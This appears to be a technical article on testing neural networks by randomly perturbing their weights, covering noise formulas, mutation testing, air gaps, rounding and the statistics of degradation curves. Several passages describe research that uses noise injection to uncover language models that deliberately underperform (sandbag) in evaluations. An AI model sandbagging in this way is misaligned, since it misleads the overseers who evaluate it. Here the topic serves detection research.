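# Testing neural networks by random weight perturbation (stochastic weight fuzzing and air-gapped mutation)

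## What it means to perturb a model's weights, and to do so in isolation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the network and usually doesn't change them afterwards. In a weight perturbation test, a tester copies the trained network, changes some or all of the copy's weights at random or by a simple rule, runs the copy, and compares its behaviour with the original's. In these tests, a network is brittle if a small change to its weights produces a large change in its behaviour.

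"Stochastic weight fuzzing" could fairly describe such a test when the changes are random, and "air-gapped mutation" could describe one run on a computer with no network connection. Neither phrase is an established term, and searching for them will miss most of the research, which is published as noise injection, weight perturbation, fault injection, or post-training or model-level mutation testing. Some AI safety researchers also use the word "fuzzing" on its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of language models that underperform on purpose, uses it to mean injecting noise into a model's weights or activations.

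### A network small enough to compute by hand

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the arithmetic with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. In the example all the biases are 0, and the weights are

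$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}4&0&-1\\1&-2&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}2&3&-1\\-7&6&4\\1&-5&9\end{bmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ come from the survey. Its example stops before the output layer, so $W_3$ is invented to complete it. Each row holds the weights on the connections leaving one neuron, and each column holds the weights on the connections entering one neuron.

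For the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer computes the sums 1, −2 and 1. Each neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with 0, so the layer's outputs, called activations, are 1, 0 and 1. From these, the second hidden layer computes the sums 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into the activations 3, 0 and 8. The output layer, which has no ReLU, gives label 1 a score of −3 + 8 = 5 and label 2 a score of 3 + 0 = 3. These scores are called logits, and the network assigns the input to the label with the larger one, label 1.

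Weights and activations are both numbers inside the network, but the 21 weights are stored in a file on disk and stay the same for every input. The network computes new activations for each input, and they exist only while it processes that input.

To turn logits into probabilities, a program raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Label 1 gets $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, about 0.88. The loss measures how far the probabilities are from the correct answer. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.13 if label 1 is correct and about 2.13 if label 2 is. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many examples.

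A large language model has the same kinds of components on a much larger scale. Its input is text split into fragments called tokens, and it outputs a logit for every possible next token. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of two of the underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, has roughly 70 billion weights, compared with 21 in the example.

### Changing the input, the activations or the weights

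A tester can disturb the small network in several places. The table gives the logits for labels 1 and 2, in that order, on two inputs.

| Change | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 3 | −8 and 20 |
| Replace the input (0, 1) with (0.1, 1) | 3.0 and 3.7 | −8 and 20 |
| Subtract 3 from the last activation of the second hidden layer | 2 and 3 | −11 and 20 |
| Lower the weight 9 in $W_2$ to 6 | 2 and 3 | −8 and 20 |
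| Lower the weight 9 in $W_2$ to 8 | 4 and 3 | −8 and 20 |
| Raise the weight 6 in $W_2$ to 600 | 5 and 3 | −8 and 20 |

Changing the input affects one run and leaves the network unchanged. Much of the research on robustness studies such changes, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ so slightly from ordinary ones that a person may not notice, but that the network labels differently. In the table, adding 0.1 to one number changes the input's label from 1 to 2.

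A tester can change an activation while the network is running, without changing the input or the stored weights. On the input (0, 1), subtracting 3 from one activation produces exactly the same logits as lowering the weight from 9 to 6. On (1, 0), the two interventions have different effects. Subtracting 3 from the activation still lowers a logit from −8 to −11, but lowering the weight changes nothing, because the network multiplies that weight by a neuron's output, which is 0 for this input. A weight change stays in place for every later input, but its effect depends on the input, so testing an altered model on a single question reveals little about it.

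Anyone who can use a model can change its input, but changing its weights requires having the weight file or a machine that holds it. The model's developer and auditors with access to its internals can therefore run weight perturbation tests, and so can anyone else if the developer has published the weights.

### Fuzzing, from inputs to weights

Software engineers use fuzzing to find bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of random data, some of it invalid, and watches for crashes and other failures. Many fuzzers start from valid data and corrupt it. To test a program that opens images, one might take a proper image file, alter a few bytes, have the program open the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The engineer doesn't need a theory of where the bugs are, but fuzzing cannot show that none remain.

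Engineers who fuzz a neural network usually change its inputs too. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) mutate inputs at random, guided by a coverage metric, which measures how much of the network's range of internal states the tests have exercised. They look for numerical errors, inputs on which a network and its lower-precision copy disagree, and undesirable output from language models that write one character at a time. DeepConcolic has a simpler fuzzer, documented in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021). It mutates images from a seed folder and stops after 1,000 iterations unless the user sets another limit.

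To fuzz the weights, the tester holds the test inputs fixed and randomises the network. The procedure resembles input fuzzing, but a failure means something different. A corrupted image that crashes a program reveals a bug, because a user could submit that image. If a network produces nonsense after someone adds random numbers to its weights, that doesn't by itself reveal a fault in the original, which will never run with those weights unless something damages them. Drawing a conclusion about the original network requires a further argument, for example that failing memory chips could cause similar damage, or that a little noise disrupts one learned behaviour before it disrupts others. Much of the disagreement over what weight noise can establish is about such arguments, which vary considerably in strength.

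Failures are also harder to recognise than a crash, because a network with altered weights nearly always produces output in the right format and with no error message. The tester must therefore decide beforehand which outputs count as failures, such as a wrong label, a lower score on a set of questions, or an answer to a request that the original model refused.

### Mutation testing, from code to weights

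Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can detect faults. A program may pass all its tests because it is sound or because the tests are weak, so the engineer deliberately introduces a fault and runs the tests again. For example, if a line of code admits people aged 18 or over, the engineer might change it to admit only people over 18. Tests with a ten-year-old and a thirty-year-old would give the same results as before, but a test with an eighteen-year-old would expose the change.

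Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, define the standard terms. A rule for altering the program is a mutation operator, and each altered copy is a mutant. Tests kill a mutant if its output on them differs from the original's; otherwise the mutant survives. Mutants that survive because the alteration doesn't change what the program does are called equivalent mutants. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent. A high score is evidence that the tests are good, but it doesn't directly show whether the program is correct.

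The same ideas apply to the small network. Lowering the weight 9 to 6 produces a mutant. A test set that contains only the input (1, 0) doesn't kill it, but one that also contains (0, 1) does. Lowering the 9 to 8 produces a mutant that is harder to classify, because one logit changes but the label stays the same. Whether the tests kill it depends on whether the tester compares logits or labels. Ordinary programs can raise the same difficulty, but it is the normal case with networks, because nearly every change to an active weight shifts some output.

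The network also has equivalent mutants. The middle neuron of the first hidden layer computes −2 times the second input. Huang and colleagues restrict inputs to values between 0 and 1, so the result is never positive and the neuron always outputs 0. The weights −7, 6 and 4 on its outgoing connections can therefore take any value without effect. No test could kill the mutant that replaces 6 with 600, so its survival shouldn't count against the tests. This can be seen by inspection in a network with 21 weights, but in a large network it is generally hard to tell a mutant that no input could expose from one that the available inputs happen to miss.

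Ghanbari and colleagues distinguish source-based mutation, which changes the code that defines a network, from model-based mutation, which changes its neurons or learned weights directly. Only model-based mutation is a weight perturbation test. Huang and colleagues call it model-level mutation and give as examples changing weights and shuffling them between neurons. The terms "mutation" and "fuzzing" overlap confusingly. In the fuzzing literature, "mutation" often means a random change to an input, as in TensorFuzz, while one of the standard mutation operators for weights is called Gaussian Fuzzing. It is therefore better to classify an experiment by what it changed than by what its authors called it.

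### Air gaps and sandboxes

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control. Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body, adopted the definition word for word in its 2015 glossary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on that glossary for its online *Glossary*, but warns readers not to treat the entries there as "official" or "preferred".

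Read literally, a ban on physical connections does not mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes Ben Wilson's suggestion, made that year in a mailing-list discussion of security rules, to add the words "or wirelessly". NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, which also comes from the 2015 glossary, uses "air gap" more loosely, for the point at which a responsible person reliably reviews a system's output before it goes any further. In that sense, a computer could have both an air gap and a network cable. For tests on altered models, the useful meaning is the stricter one, that the test machine has no network connection, wired or wireless, to anything else.

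A sandbox differs from an air gap. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a controlled environment in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually with restricted access to files or the network. The computer running the sandbox may well be online. Software confines the application, and that software can have flaws or the wrong settings. An air gap removes the network connection that the software would otherwise have to guard. It does not restrict what a program does on the isolated machine, so a careful tester may want to run a sandbox on an air-gapped machine.

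How much isolation a test needs depends on what the model is connected to. A model that only outputs logits cannot send an email or delete a file unless other software turns its output into commands, as happens with language models that operate tools. The reason to isolate such a system is that nobody knows in advance what an altered copy will output. Isolation does not change the perturbation itself. Adding the same random numbers to the same weights produces the same altered model whether or not the computer has a network connection, so weight-noise experiments run on ordinary connected machines are just as informative about brittleness.

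### What testers want to find out

People perturb weights for three quite different reasons, and each of them comes with its own idea of a good result.

Engineers who put neural networks into cars, satellites or data centres perturb the weights to test whether a model still works when hardware introduces errors. Memory faults can flip a stored bit, and some hardware stores weights only approximately. The perturbation simulates these errors, and the engineers hope that the model's performance barely changes. They also need to know how closely the simulated errors match real ones.

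People who maintain a set of tests want to know whether it would reveal a damaged model, so they use mutated models to evaluate the tests. If a mutant scores as well as the original, the tests have missed the damage, unless it is an equivalent mutant, meaning one that behaves the same as the original.

Safety researchers ask whether noise exposes behaviour that ordinary testing misses. A model may not display a capability in an evaluation, either because its developer trained it to hide the capability or, as some researchers fear for future systems, because it underperforms on purpose. Random damage should make a model worse at a task it is already doing as well as it can. If noise improves its performance, concealment is one of several possible explanations. Similarly, a model that normally refuses harmful requests might stop refusing them after a small change to its weights.

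The same result can therefore count for or against a model, or have no bearing on its merits. Suppose modest noise halves a model's score on a benchmark. To an engineer worried about memory errors, the drop suggests that the model is fragile. The benchmark's maintainer can take it as a good sign, because the benchmark detected the damage. A researcher looking for hidden capabilities learns very little, because noise would be expected to lower the score of a model without hidden capabilities too.

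## How random weight perturbations are written down

"Adding noise" to a network can mean, for example, changing every weight slightly or changing only a few weights by a large amount. A formula for the noise removes this ambiguity. In the formulas below, $\theta$ is the list of all the weights in a network and $d$ is the number of weights.

### One noise scale for every weight

The most common formula is

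$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\,\epsilon(s), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale $\sigma$ multiplies all of them, so about 68% of the weights move by less than $\sigma$ and about 95% by less than $2\sigma$. The seed $s$ determines which random numbers the computer generates.

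*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) uses this formula with σ = 0.005 to explore the weights around those of a pretrained language model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tries values of σ from 0 to 0.01 on models that underperform on purpose. The formula is also standard in evolution strategies, a training method that makes many noised copies of a model, scores each copy, and shifts the weights towards the noise used in the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies it to all the parameters of a language model, and *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) uses 30 draws per training step at σ = 0.001.

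A noise scale is hard to interpret without comparing it with the weights. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The length of the noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is very close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is about $83{,}700\sigma$ for this model.

| Noise scale σ | Compared with the weights' standard deviation | Total length of the noise |
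|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 8.4 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 84 |
| 0.005 | 25% | 418 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 837 |

The weights themselves have a length of about 1,673, so noise at σ = 0.01 moves the model half as far as setting every weight to zero would. With $d$ at 7 billion, the length of the noise typically varies by only about one part in 100,000 between draws, because the large and small random numbers average out over so many weights. All noised models at a given σ therefore lie at nearly the same distance from the original and differ only in direction.

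The formula uses the same σ for every weight, regardless of the weight's size or role. At σ = 0.005, a weight of 0.001 changes sign about 42% of the time, while a weight of 0.02 almost never does, because that would take a four-σ draw.

### Noise measured against the weights

One alternative is to make the noise proportional to each weight:

$$w' = w\,(1 + \rho\,\epsilon).$$

With ρ = 0.05, a typical weight changes by about 5% of its size. Large weights move the most, and a weight of exactly zero never moves. This is a reasonable model of errors that grow with the stored number, such as rounding errors. Rounding a weight to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, shifts it by at most 1/256 of its size (*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, 2026).

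Another option is to fix the size of the noise layer by layer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, draw a Gaussian direction $D_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ and rescale it to the length of that layer's weights $W_\ell$:

$$W_\ell' = W_\ell + c\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert D_\ell\rVert}\,D_\ell.$$

The bars denote the length as defined above. Each layer moves by a fraction $c$ of its own length, so $c = 0.25$ moves every layer by a quarter of its length. Peng and colleagues go up to half in either direction, because they found the language models they tested completely broken beyond that. For a layer whose weights have standard deviation 0.02, $c = 0.5$ corresponds to σ = 0.01. The two formulas give very different results for a layer whose weights are all near 1, because noise with σ = 0.01 barely changes the weights, while $c = 0.5$ changes each by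 about 0.5.

Noise is normalised by layer because different weights can compute the same function. In the small network of the previous section, multiplying every weight in $W_1$ by 10 and dividing every weight in $W_2$ by 10 leaves the logits the same for every input, because ReLU preserves the factor of 10. But the weight 9 is now 0.9, and lowering it by 0.3 flips the label on the input (0, 1), where the original network required a reduction of 3. A test with one σ for all weights would make the second layer of the rescaled network look far more fragile, although the two networks behave identically without noise. Noise normalised by layer scales with the weights, so the test gives the same result for both networks.

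Whether to use a fixed σ or normalise the perturbation depends on the purpose of the test. A fixed σ suits an engineer whose memory chips produce errors of a fixed size, even though the result then depends on how the developer scaled the layers. Normalising is easier to justify when comparing how flat the loss is around two models.

### Noise scaled by how strongly the output reacts

Weights of equal size can matter to very different degrees. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, wanted to evolve large networks by random change, and ordinary Gaussian noise on thousands or millions of weights kept destroying what the networks could already do. They therefore measured the size of a perturbation δ by its effect on the outputs. They record $I$ inputs $x_i$ and define

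$$\text{Divergence}(\delta) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i\sum_k \bigl(y_k(x_i;\,w) - y_k(x_i;\,w+\delta)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is the network's $k$-th output. In the small network, with the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), lowering the weight 9 to 8 changes one logit by 1 on one of the two inputs, for a divergence of 0.5. Lowering it to 6 gives 4.5.

The simpler operator, safe mutation through rescaling, picks a random direction and then searches for the perturbation length that produces a chosen divergence in the network's outputs. It needs only extra runs of the network on the recorded inputs. But a few very sensitive weights can produce all of that divergence, so the search shrinks the noise on all the other weights as well.

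Safe mutation through gradients adjusts each weight separately. The gradient $\partial y_k/\partial w$ is the rate at which output $k$ changes as the weight $w$ changes. The operator combines these rates into a sensitivity for each weight and divides that weight's noise by it:

$$s_w = \sqrt{\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{1}{I}\sum_i\Bigl|\frac{\partial y_k(x_i)}{\partial w}\Bigr|\Bigr)^2}, \qquad \delta_w^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\delta_w}{s_w}.$$

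For the single input (0, 1), the weight 9 affects only the first logit, at a rate of 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The weight from the second input to the last neuron of the first hidden layer affects both logits through the later layers, at rates of 8 and 1. Its sensitivity is therefore $\sqrt{65}$, about 8.1, and the operator adds about an eighth as much noise to it as to the weight 9.

The weight 6 on the output of a neuron that never fires has a sensitivity of 0. Dividing by it fails, so a program has to set a minimum sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0 can also mislead, because gradients describe only the effects of small changes. On the input (0, 1), the middle neuron of the second hidden layer receives −2 and outputs 0, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect and their gradients are all 0. But raising one of those weights from 3 to 6 switches the neuron on and moves the second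 logit from 3 to 4.

Computing the absolute values requires a separate pass through the network for every recorded input, so Lehman and colleagues also tried a version that takes less computation, which sums the gradients over all inputs without taking absolute values. If a weight pushes an output up on some inputs and down on others, the sum can come out near 0 and the weight looks safer to change than it is. Another version estimates the sensitivity from the curvature of the divergence along the chosen random direction, because the slope is always 0 at the unaltered weights, where the two networks being compared are the same.

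A tester who measures brittleness by choosing noise that changes the outputs by a set amount can't report that amount as a finding. The length of the noise vector needed to produce the change is still informative, as is the effect on a score that the tester didn't use to choose the noise.

### Low-rank noise

Gaussian noise on a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns needs $mn$ random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, save memory and time by multiplying two thin random matrices:

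$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^\top, \qquad W' = W + \sigma E.$$

$A$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 perturbation needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

The factor $1/\sqrt r$ keeps the size of the noise independent of the rank. Each entry of $AB^\top$ is a sum of $r$ products of two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product also has variance 1, so the sum has variance $r$, and dividing by $\sqrt r$ brings the variance back to 1. An entry of $\sigma E$ therefore has standard deviation $\sigma$, as with direct noise.

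The noise still has a different distribution from direct noise. A product of two Gaussian numbers is more often tiny and more often very large than a single Gaussian number. At rank 1, a weight moves by more than 4σ about 1 time in 150, compared with 1 in 16,000 for direct noise. The difference shrinks as the rank $r$ grows. The fourth moment of an entry is $3 + 6/r$, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian number, so it falls from 9 at rank 1 to 3.4 at rank 16.

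The entries also depend on one another. At rank 1, every row of the noise is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the noise can shift the layer's output along only one line, whatever activations enter. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) describes this geometrically. Low-rank perturbations have the same covariance as dense ones but occupy zero volume in the space of matrices. Their typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{mn}$, the same as for direct noise, so reporting only σ or only the length would not distinguish the two kinds of noise.

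This has little effect on training if the score changes linearly over the range of the noise. Under that assumption, Kaya and Hashemi calculate that rank 1 adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance of an evolution-strategy update for a matrix 4,096 wide. But an update averages many draws, while a brittleness test often measures the worst of them, where the heavier tails and the shared direction could matter.

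### Noise through LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product developers add to a weight matrix, usually to fine-tune a model cheaply. A tester can fill the pair with noise instead. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) gives the usual form,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $r$ is again the rank and α is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose all entries of both matrices are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Each product of two entries has variance $\tau^4$, and each entry of $BA$ adds up $r$ of them. The change to a single weight then has

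$$\text{variance} = \frac{\alpha^2}{r^2}\cdot r\,\tau^4 = \frac{\alpha^2\tau^4}{r}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\alpha\,\tau^2}{\sqrt r}.$$

To imitate direct noise of scale σ, the tester sets the standard deviation equal to σ and solves for τ:

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma\sqrt r}{\alpha}}.$$

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues also convert by matching variances, but they assume a division by $r^2$ rather than deriving it from the adapter's scaling factor. They divide the variance of $BA$, which is $r\tau^4$, by $r^2$ and get $\tau = r^{1/4}\sqrt{\sigma}$. This agrees with the formula above only if α = 1. For any other α, the weights receive noise of scale ασ instead of σ.

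Assuming α = 1 can make the noise much larger than intended. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) lists α = r and α = 2r as common choices. For rank 16 and an intended σ of 0.005, the conversion that assumes α = 1 gives τ of about 0.141. In an adapter with α = 16, that τ produces an effective noise scale of 0.08, four times the standard deviation of the weights in the 7-billion-weight example. The correct τ for α = 16 is about 0.035. Anyone repeating a LoRA noise experiment therefore needs to know α as well as the rank and τ.

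Getting the variance right still leaves the heavy tails and the shared directions of low-rank noise. It also assumes that the adapter holds nothing but noise. If a tester adds noise $N_B$ and $N_A$ to an adapter that a developer has already trained, the product becomes

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A) = BA + N_BA + BN_A + N_BN_A,$$

and the two middle terms depend on the trained values. The formula for τ accounts only for the last term.

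### Random bit flips

All the noise so far can move a weight by any amount. Damage to digital memory moves it in jumps. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, model it with one number, the bit error rate $p$: every stored bit of every weight flips with probability $p$. If flips are independent and a weight has $m$ bits, then

$$P(\text{a given weight changes}) = 1-(1-p)^m, \qquad \text{expected flips} = p\,m\,d.$$

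With 8-bit weights and $p$ = 1%, about 7.7% of the weights change. The size of a change depends on which bit flips. If the 256 possible values are evenly spaced from −0.1 to 0.1, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by about 0.0008, and flipping the highest bit moves it by about 0.1, half the range.

The root-mean-square change over all weights in this example is about 0.012, close to that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.012. But Gaussian noise would change practically every weight and would almost never move one by 0.1, so a network's tolerance of one kind of damage is weak evidence about its tolerance of the other.

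In the model of Stutz and colleagues, bits that fail at a low error rate $p$ also fail at every higher rate on the same memory, so raising $p$ keeps the existing errors and adds new ones. A tester who wants comparable results at several error rates should simulate errors this way rather than draw a new set of flips for each rate.

### Rounding in bfloat16

The formulas for Gaussian noise assume that a computer can store any number. In practice it stores the nearest one its format allows. The bfloat16 format keeps 8 significant binary digits, as *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) notes, so the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. For numbers from $2^{-6}$ (0.015625) up to $2^{-5}$ (0.03125), the gap is

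$$2^{-6}\times 2^{-7} = 2^{-13} \approx 0.000122.$$

A weight of 0.02 falls in this range, and the format stores it as 0.0200195. If the noise added to it is smaller than half a gap, about 0.000061, rounding returns the weight to its previous value. At σ = 0.0001, this happens to 46% of such weights. Most of the rest move by one full gap, which is more than σ, so the typical change across all of them stays near 0.0001 even though nearly half don't change. At σ = 0.00002, only about one weight in 400 would change. At σ = 0.005, only about 1% of weights of this size would stay the same.

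The gaps between representable values are smaller for smaller weights. Around 0.001 the gap is about 0.0000076, so rounding barely changes noise of scale 0.0001. Even when the formula uses one σ for all weights, rounding often removes the smallest noise from large weights.

The same effect occurs in training, where many updates are tiny. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identifies rounding to the nearest value as the bottleneck in pure 16-bit training because it cancels small updates. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in the copy that generates text changed at each training step under ordinary rounding, compared with 2–15% under an unbiased rounding method. Stochastic rounding, one unbiased method, rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It would preserve small noise on average, but it would add its own randomness,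 which a tester would also have to record.

Rounding can also damage the original model. To avoid holding two copies of a large model in memory, some programs add the noise to the weights, run the test, and then subtract the same noise. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes this procedure. With exact arithmetic it would restore every weight. In bfloat16, take a stored weight of 0.000999 and noise of 0.005:

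1. The sum is 0.005999. Gaps between numbers of this size are wider, and the nearest available value is 0.006012.
2. Subtracting 0.005 leaves 0.001012, which rounds to 0.001015.

The restored weight is 1.5% larger than the original because rounding the larger, noised number loses some of the small weight's digits. One such error is trivial, but errors can accumulate when a program tests 500 seeds in a row on the same copy, so that later noised models start from a slightly different network. The tester can prevent this by reloading the original weights after every draw, or at least detect it by comparing the restored file with the original bit by bit.

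Some tools, such as *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026), leave the stored weights unchanged and randomise the rounding of arithmetic results. One of its modes rounds the result of each operation normally, then moves it up or down by one unit in its last digit with equal probability. Repeated runs show how much a model's output depends on rounding errors. Despite the name, this differs from weight fuzzing because the perturbation is new at every operation.

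### Seeds

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the noise added to a model can be recorded by storing only the seed. The noise for 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the seed takes up a few bytes. In *DART-ES* (2026), the program stores only the seed and resets the generator each time it needs the noise. It rebuilds the noise one layer at a time, so the full list is never in memory at once.

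To reproduce a perturbation, another tester needs σ, the generator, the number format, and the order in which the program visits the layers, as well as the seed. Changing the order gives each weight a different random number.

Different seeds give almost unrelated directions. Peng and colleagues cite a typical cosine similarity of $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for two random directions among $n$ weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001. Two models noised with different seeds at σ = 0.005 are therefore a Euclidean distance of about 590 apart, farther from each other than either is from the original. Because one seed gives only one sample, its effect on a model may be unusual.

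### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots a model's score against the noise scale. With $n$ seeds, each point is usually an average,

$$\bar S(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S\bigl(\theta+\sigma\,\epsilon(s_j)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the score on a fixed set of questions. For a model that is doing its best, one would expect the curve to start at the unperturbed score, stay roughly level for a while, and then fall to what guessing would achieve, such as 25% on questions with four options. The noise scale at which the curve drops is a rough measure of brittleness, but it belongs to that set of questions and that noise formula as much as to the model.

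Tice and colleagues use five seeds at each noise scale, and averaging over them can hide how much the seeds differ. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication of their work posted online, plots a separate line for each of 10 seeds across 5 noise levels, using 350 school mathematics questions. Along each line, the direction of the noise is meant to stay fixed while its size grows, because drawing new noise at every level would mix the effects of size and direction. The replication's author was not certain that the code kept the noise fixed as intended and recommended adding checks. The author also found that setting a language model to always choose its most likely output didn't guarantee identical text from one run to the next, so some of the variation between noised models may not come from their weights.

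Some lines in that experiment fall and then rise again as the same noise gets larger. A curve plotted from only two or three noise levels could easily fail to show this.

The questions add uncertainty too. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

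With 350 questions, the error from the choice of questions is about 2.6 points, so a dip or bump of a few points on a degradation curve often comes only from that choice. Adding seeds doesn't remove this error if every seed is tested on the same questions.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Some tests report the best score among all the noised models instead of the average. This raises the result even when the noise has no effect on ability. Suppose every noised model has exactly the original's 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and the tester evaluates each one on its own fresh set of 100 questions. One evaluation has only a 0.24% chance of reaching 74% or more. Among 500 independent evaluations, the chance that at least one gets there is

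$$1-(1-0.0024)^{500} \approx 70\%.$$

The expected best score is about 75%, which is about three standard deviations (3 × 4.9, or roughly 15 points) above the mean. With fewer tries, the effect is smaller but still present. The best of 30 would average about 70%, and the best of 5 about 66%. The improvement ratio, which is the best score divided by the score without noise, would be 1.25 for 500 noised models that are no better than the original.

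In a real experiment, all the noised models normally answer the same 100 questions, and at small noise scales they give many of the same answers. Their scores then vary less, and the best score exceeds the average by less. Suppose the noise never affects the answers to 80 of the questions, 50 of which the model gets right, and turns the other 20 into coin flips. The average is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the best of 500 is about 67%. The difference from the independent case depends on how often the noise changes answers, which a tester can measure by comparing the noised models' answers to each question.

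The best score can't fall as the tester tries more seeds, because adding a seed never removes an earlier success. Gan and Isola point this out for the best model's score on the questions they use for selection. Tice and colleagues plot the best score against the number of seeds, and chance alone would make the line in such a plot rise.

The usual remedy is to select models on one set of questions and measure them on another. Gan and Isola score thousands of noised models on a small training set, keep the best, and test those on separate data. In the example with 500 identical models, the winner, which scored 75%, would score 60% on average on new questions. If the noise had improved a model, it would keep some of its lead on the new questions.

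## What theory says about sensitivity to weight noise

The start of a degradation curve can be predicted with calculus. For a given small amount of noise, the average rise in a model's loss depends only on how strongly the loss curves around the trained weights.

### The average rise in loss

Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss $L$ as weight $i$ changes, and let $H_{ij}$ be the rate at which that slope changes as weight $j$ changes. The numbers $H_{ij}$ form a square table, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Near the trained weights,

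$$L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\sigma\sum_i g_i\,\epsilon_i+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i\epsilon_j.$$

Most of these terms disappear in the average over many draws. Each $\epsilon_i$ has mean 0, so the slope terms cancel. Different weights receive independent noise, so the products of two different $\epsilon$'s cancel as well. Only the squares $\epsilon_i^2$ remain, and each averages 1:

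$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]-L(\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the numbers on the Hessian's diagonal.

Two weights are enough to check the formula. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by $b$. It has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and its loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. At $a=b=1$ the loss is 0, and the Hessian is

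$$H=\begin{bmatrix}b^2&2ab-1\\2ab-1&a^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The trace is 2, so the average rise should be σ². For σ = 0.1 that is 0.01, and the exact average is 0.01005.

The loss increase from a single draw can differ greatly from this average. If both weights rise by 0.1, the output becomes 1.21 and the loss 0.022, but if one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the output is 0.99 and the loss 0.00005. At a minimum of the loss, the standard deviation of the increase across draws is $\sigma^2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H^2)/2}$, which in this example is 1.4 times the average. If a million directions were all equally curved, it would be about 0.14% of the average. Large differences between seeds at small σ, in a model near a minimum, therefore suggest that a few sharply curved directions cause most of the increase.

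According to the formula, doubling σ quadruples the rise in loss. Accuracy may not follow the same curve, because the predicted label changes only when the noise changes which logit is largest. The formula fails at larger σ, and the curvature at the original weights does not reflect neurons that the noise switches on or off. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, some curvatures may be negative, and noise could lower the average loss.

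### Flat minima and error on new data

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that a network does better on new data if its weights lie in a flat minimum, a wide region of low loss. They reasoned that where the loss barely changes, a few digits per weight are enough to specify the network, and that a network with a short description can memorise fewer chance details of its training data.

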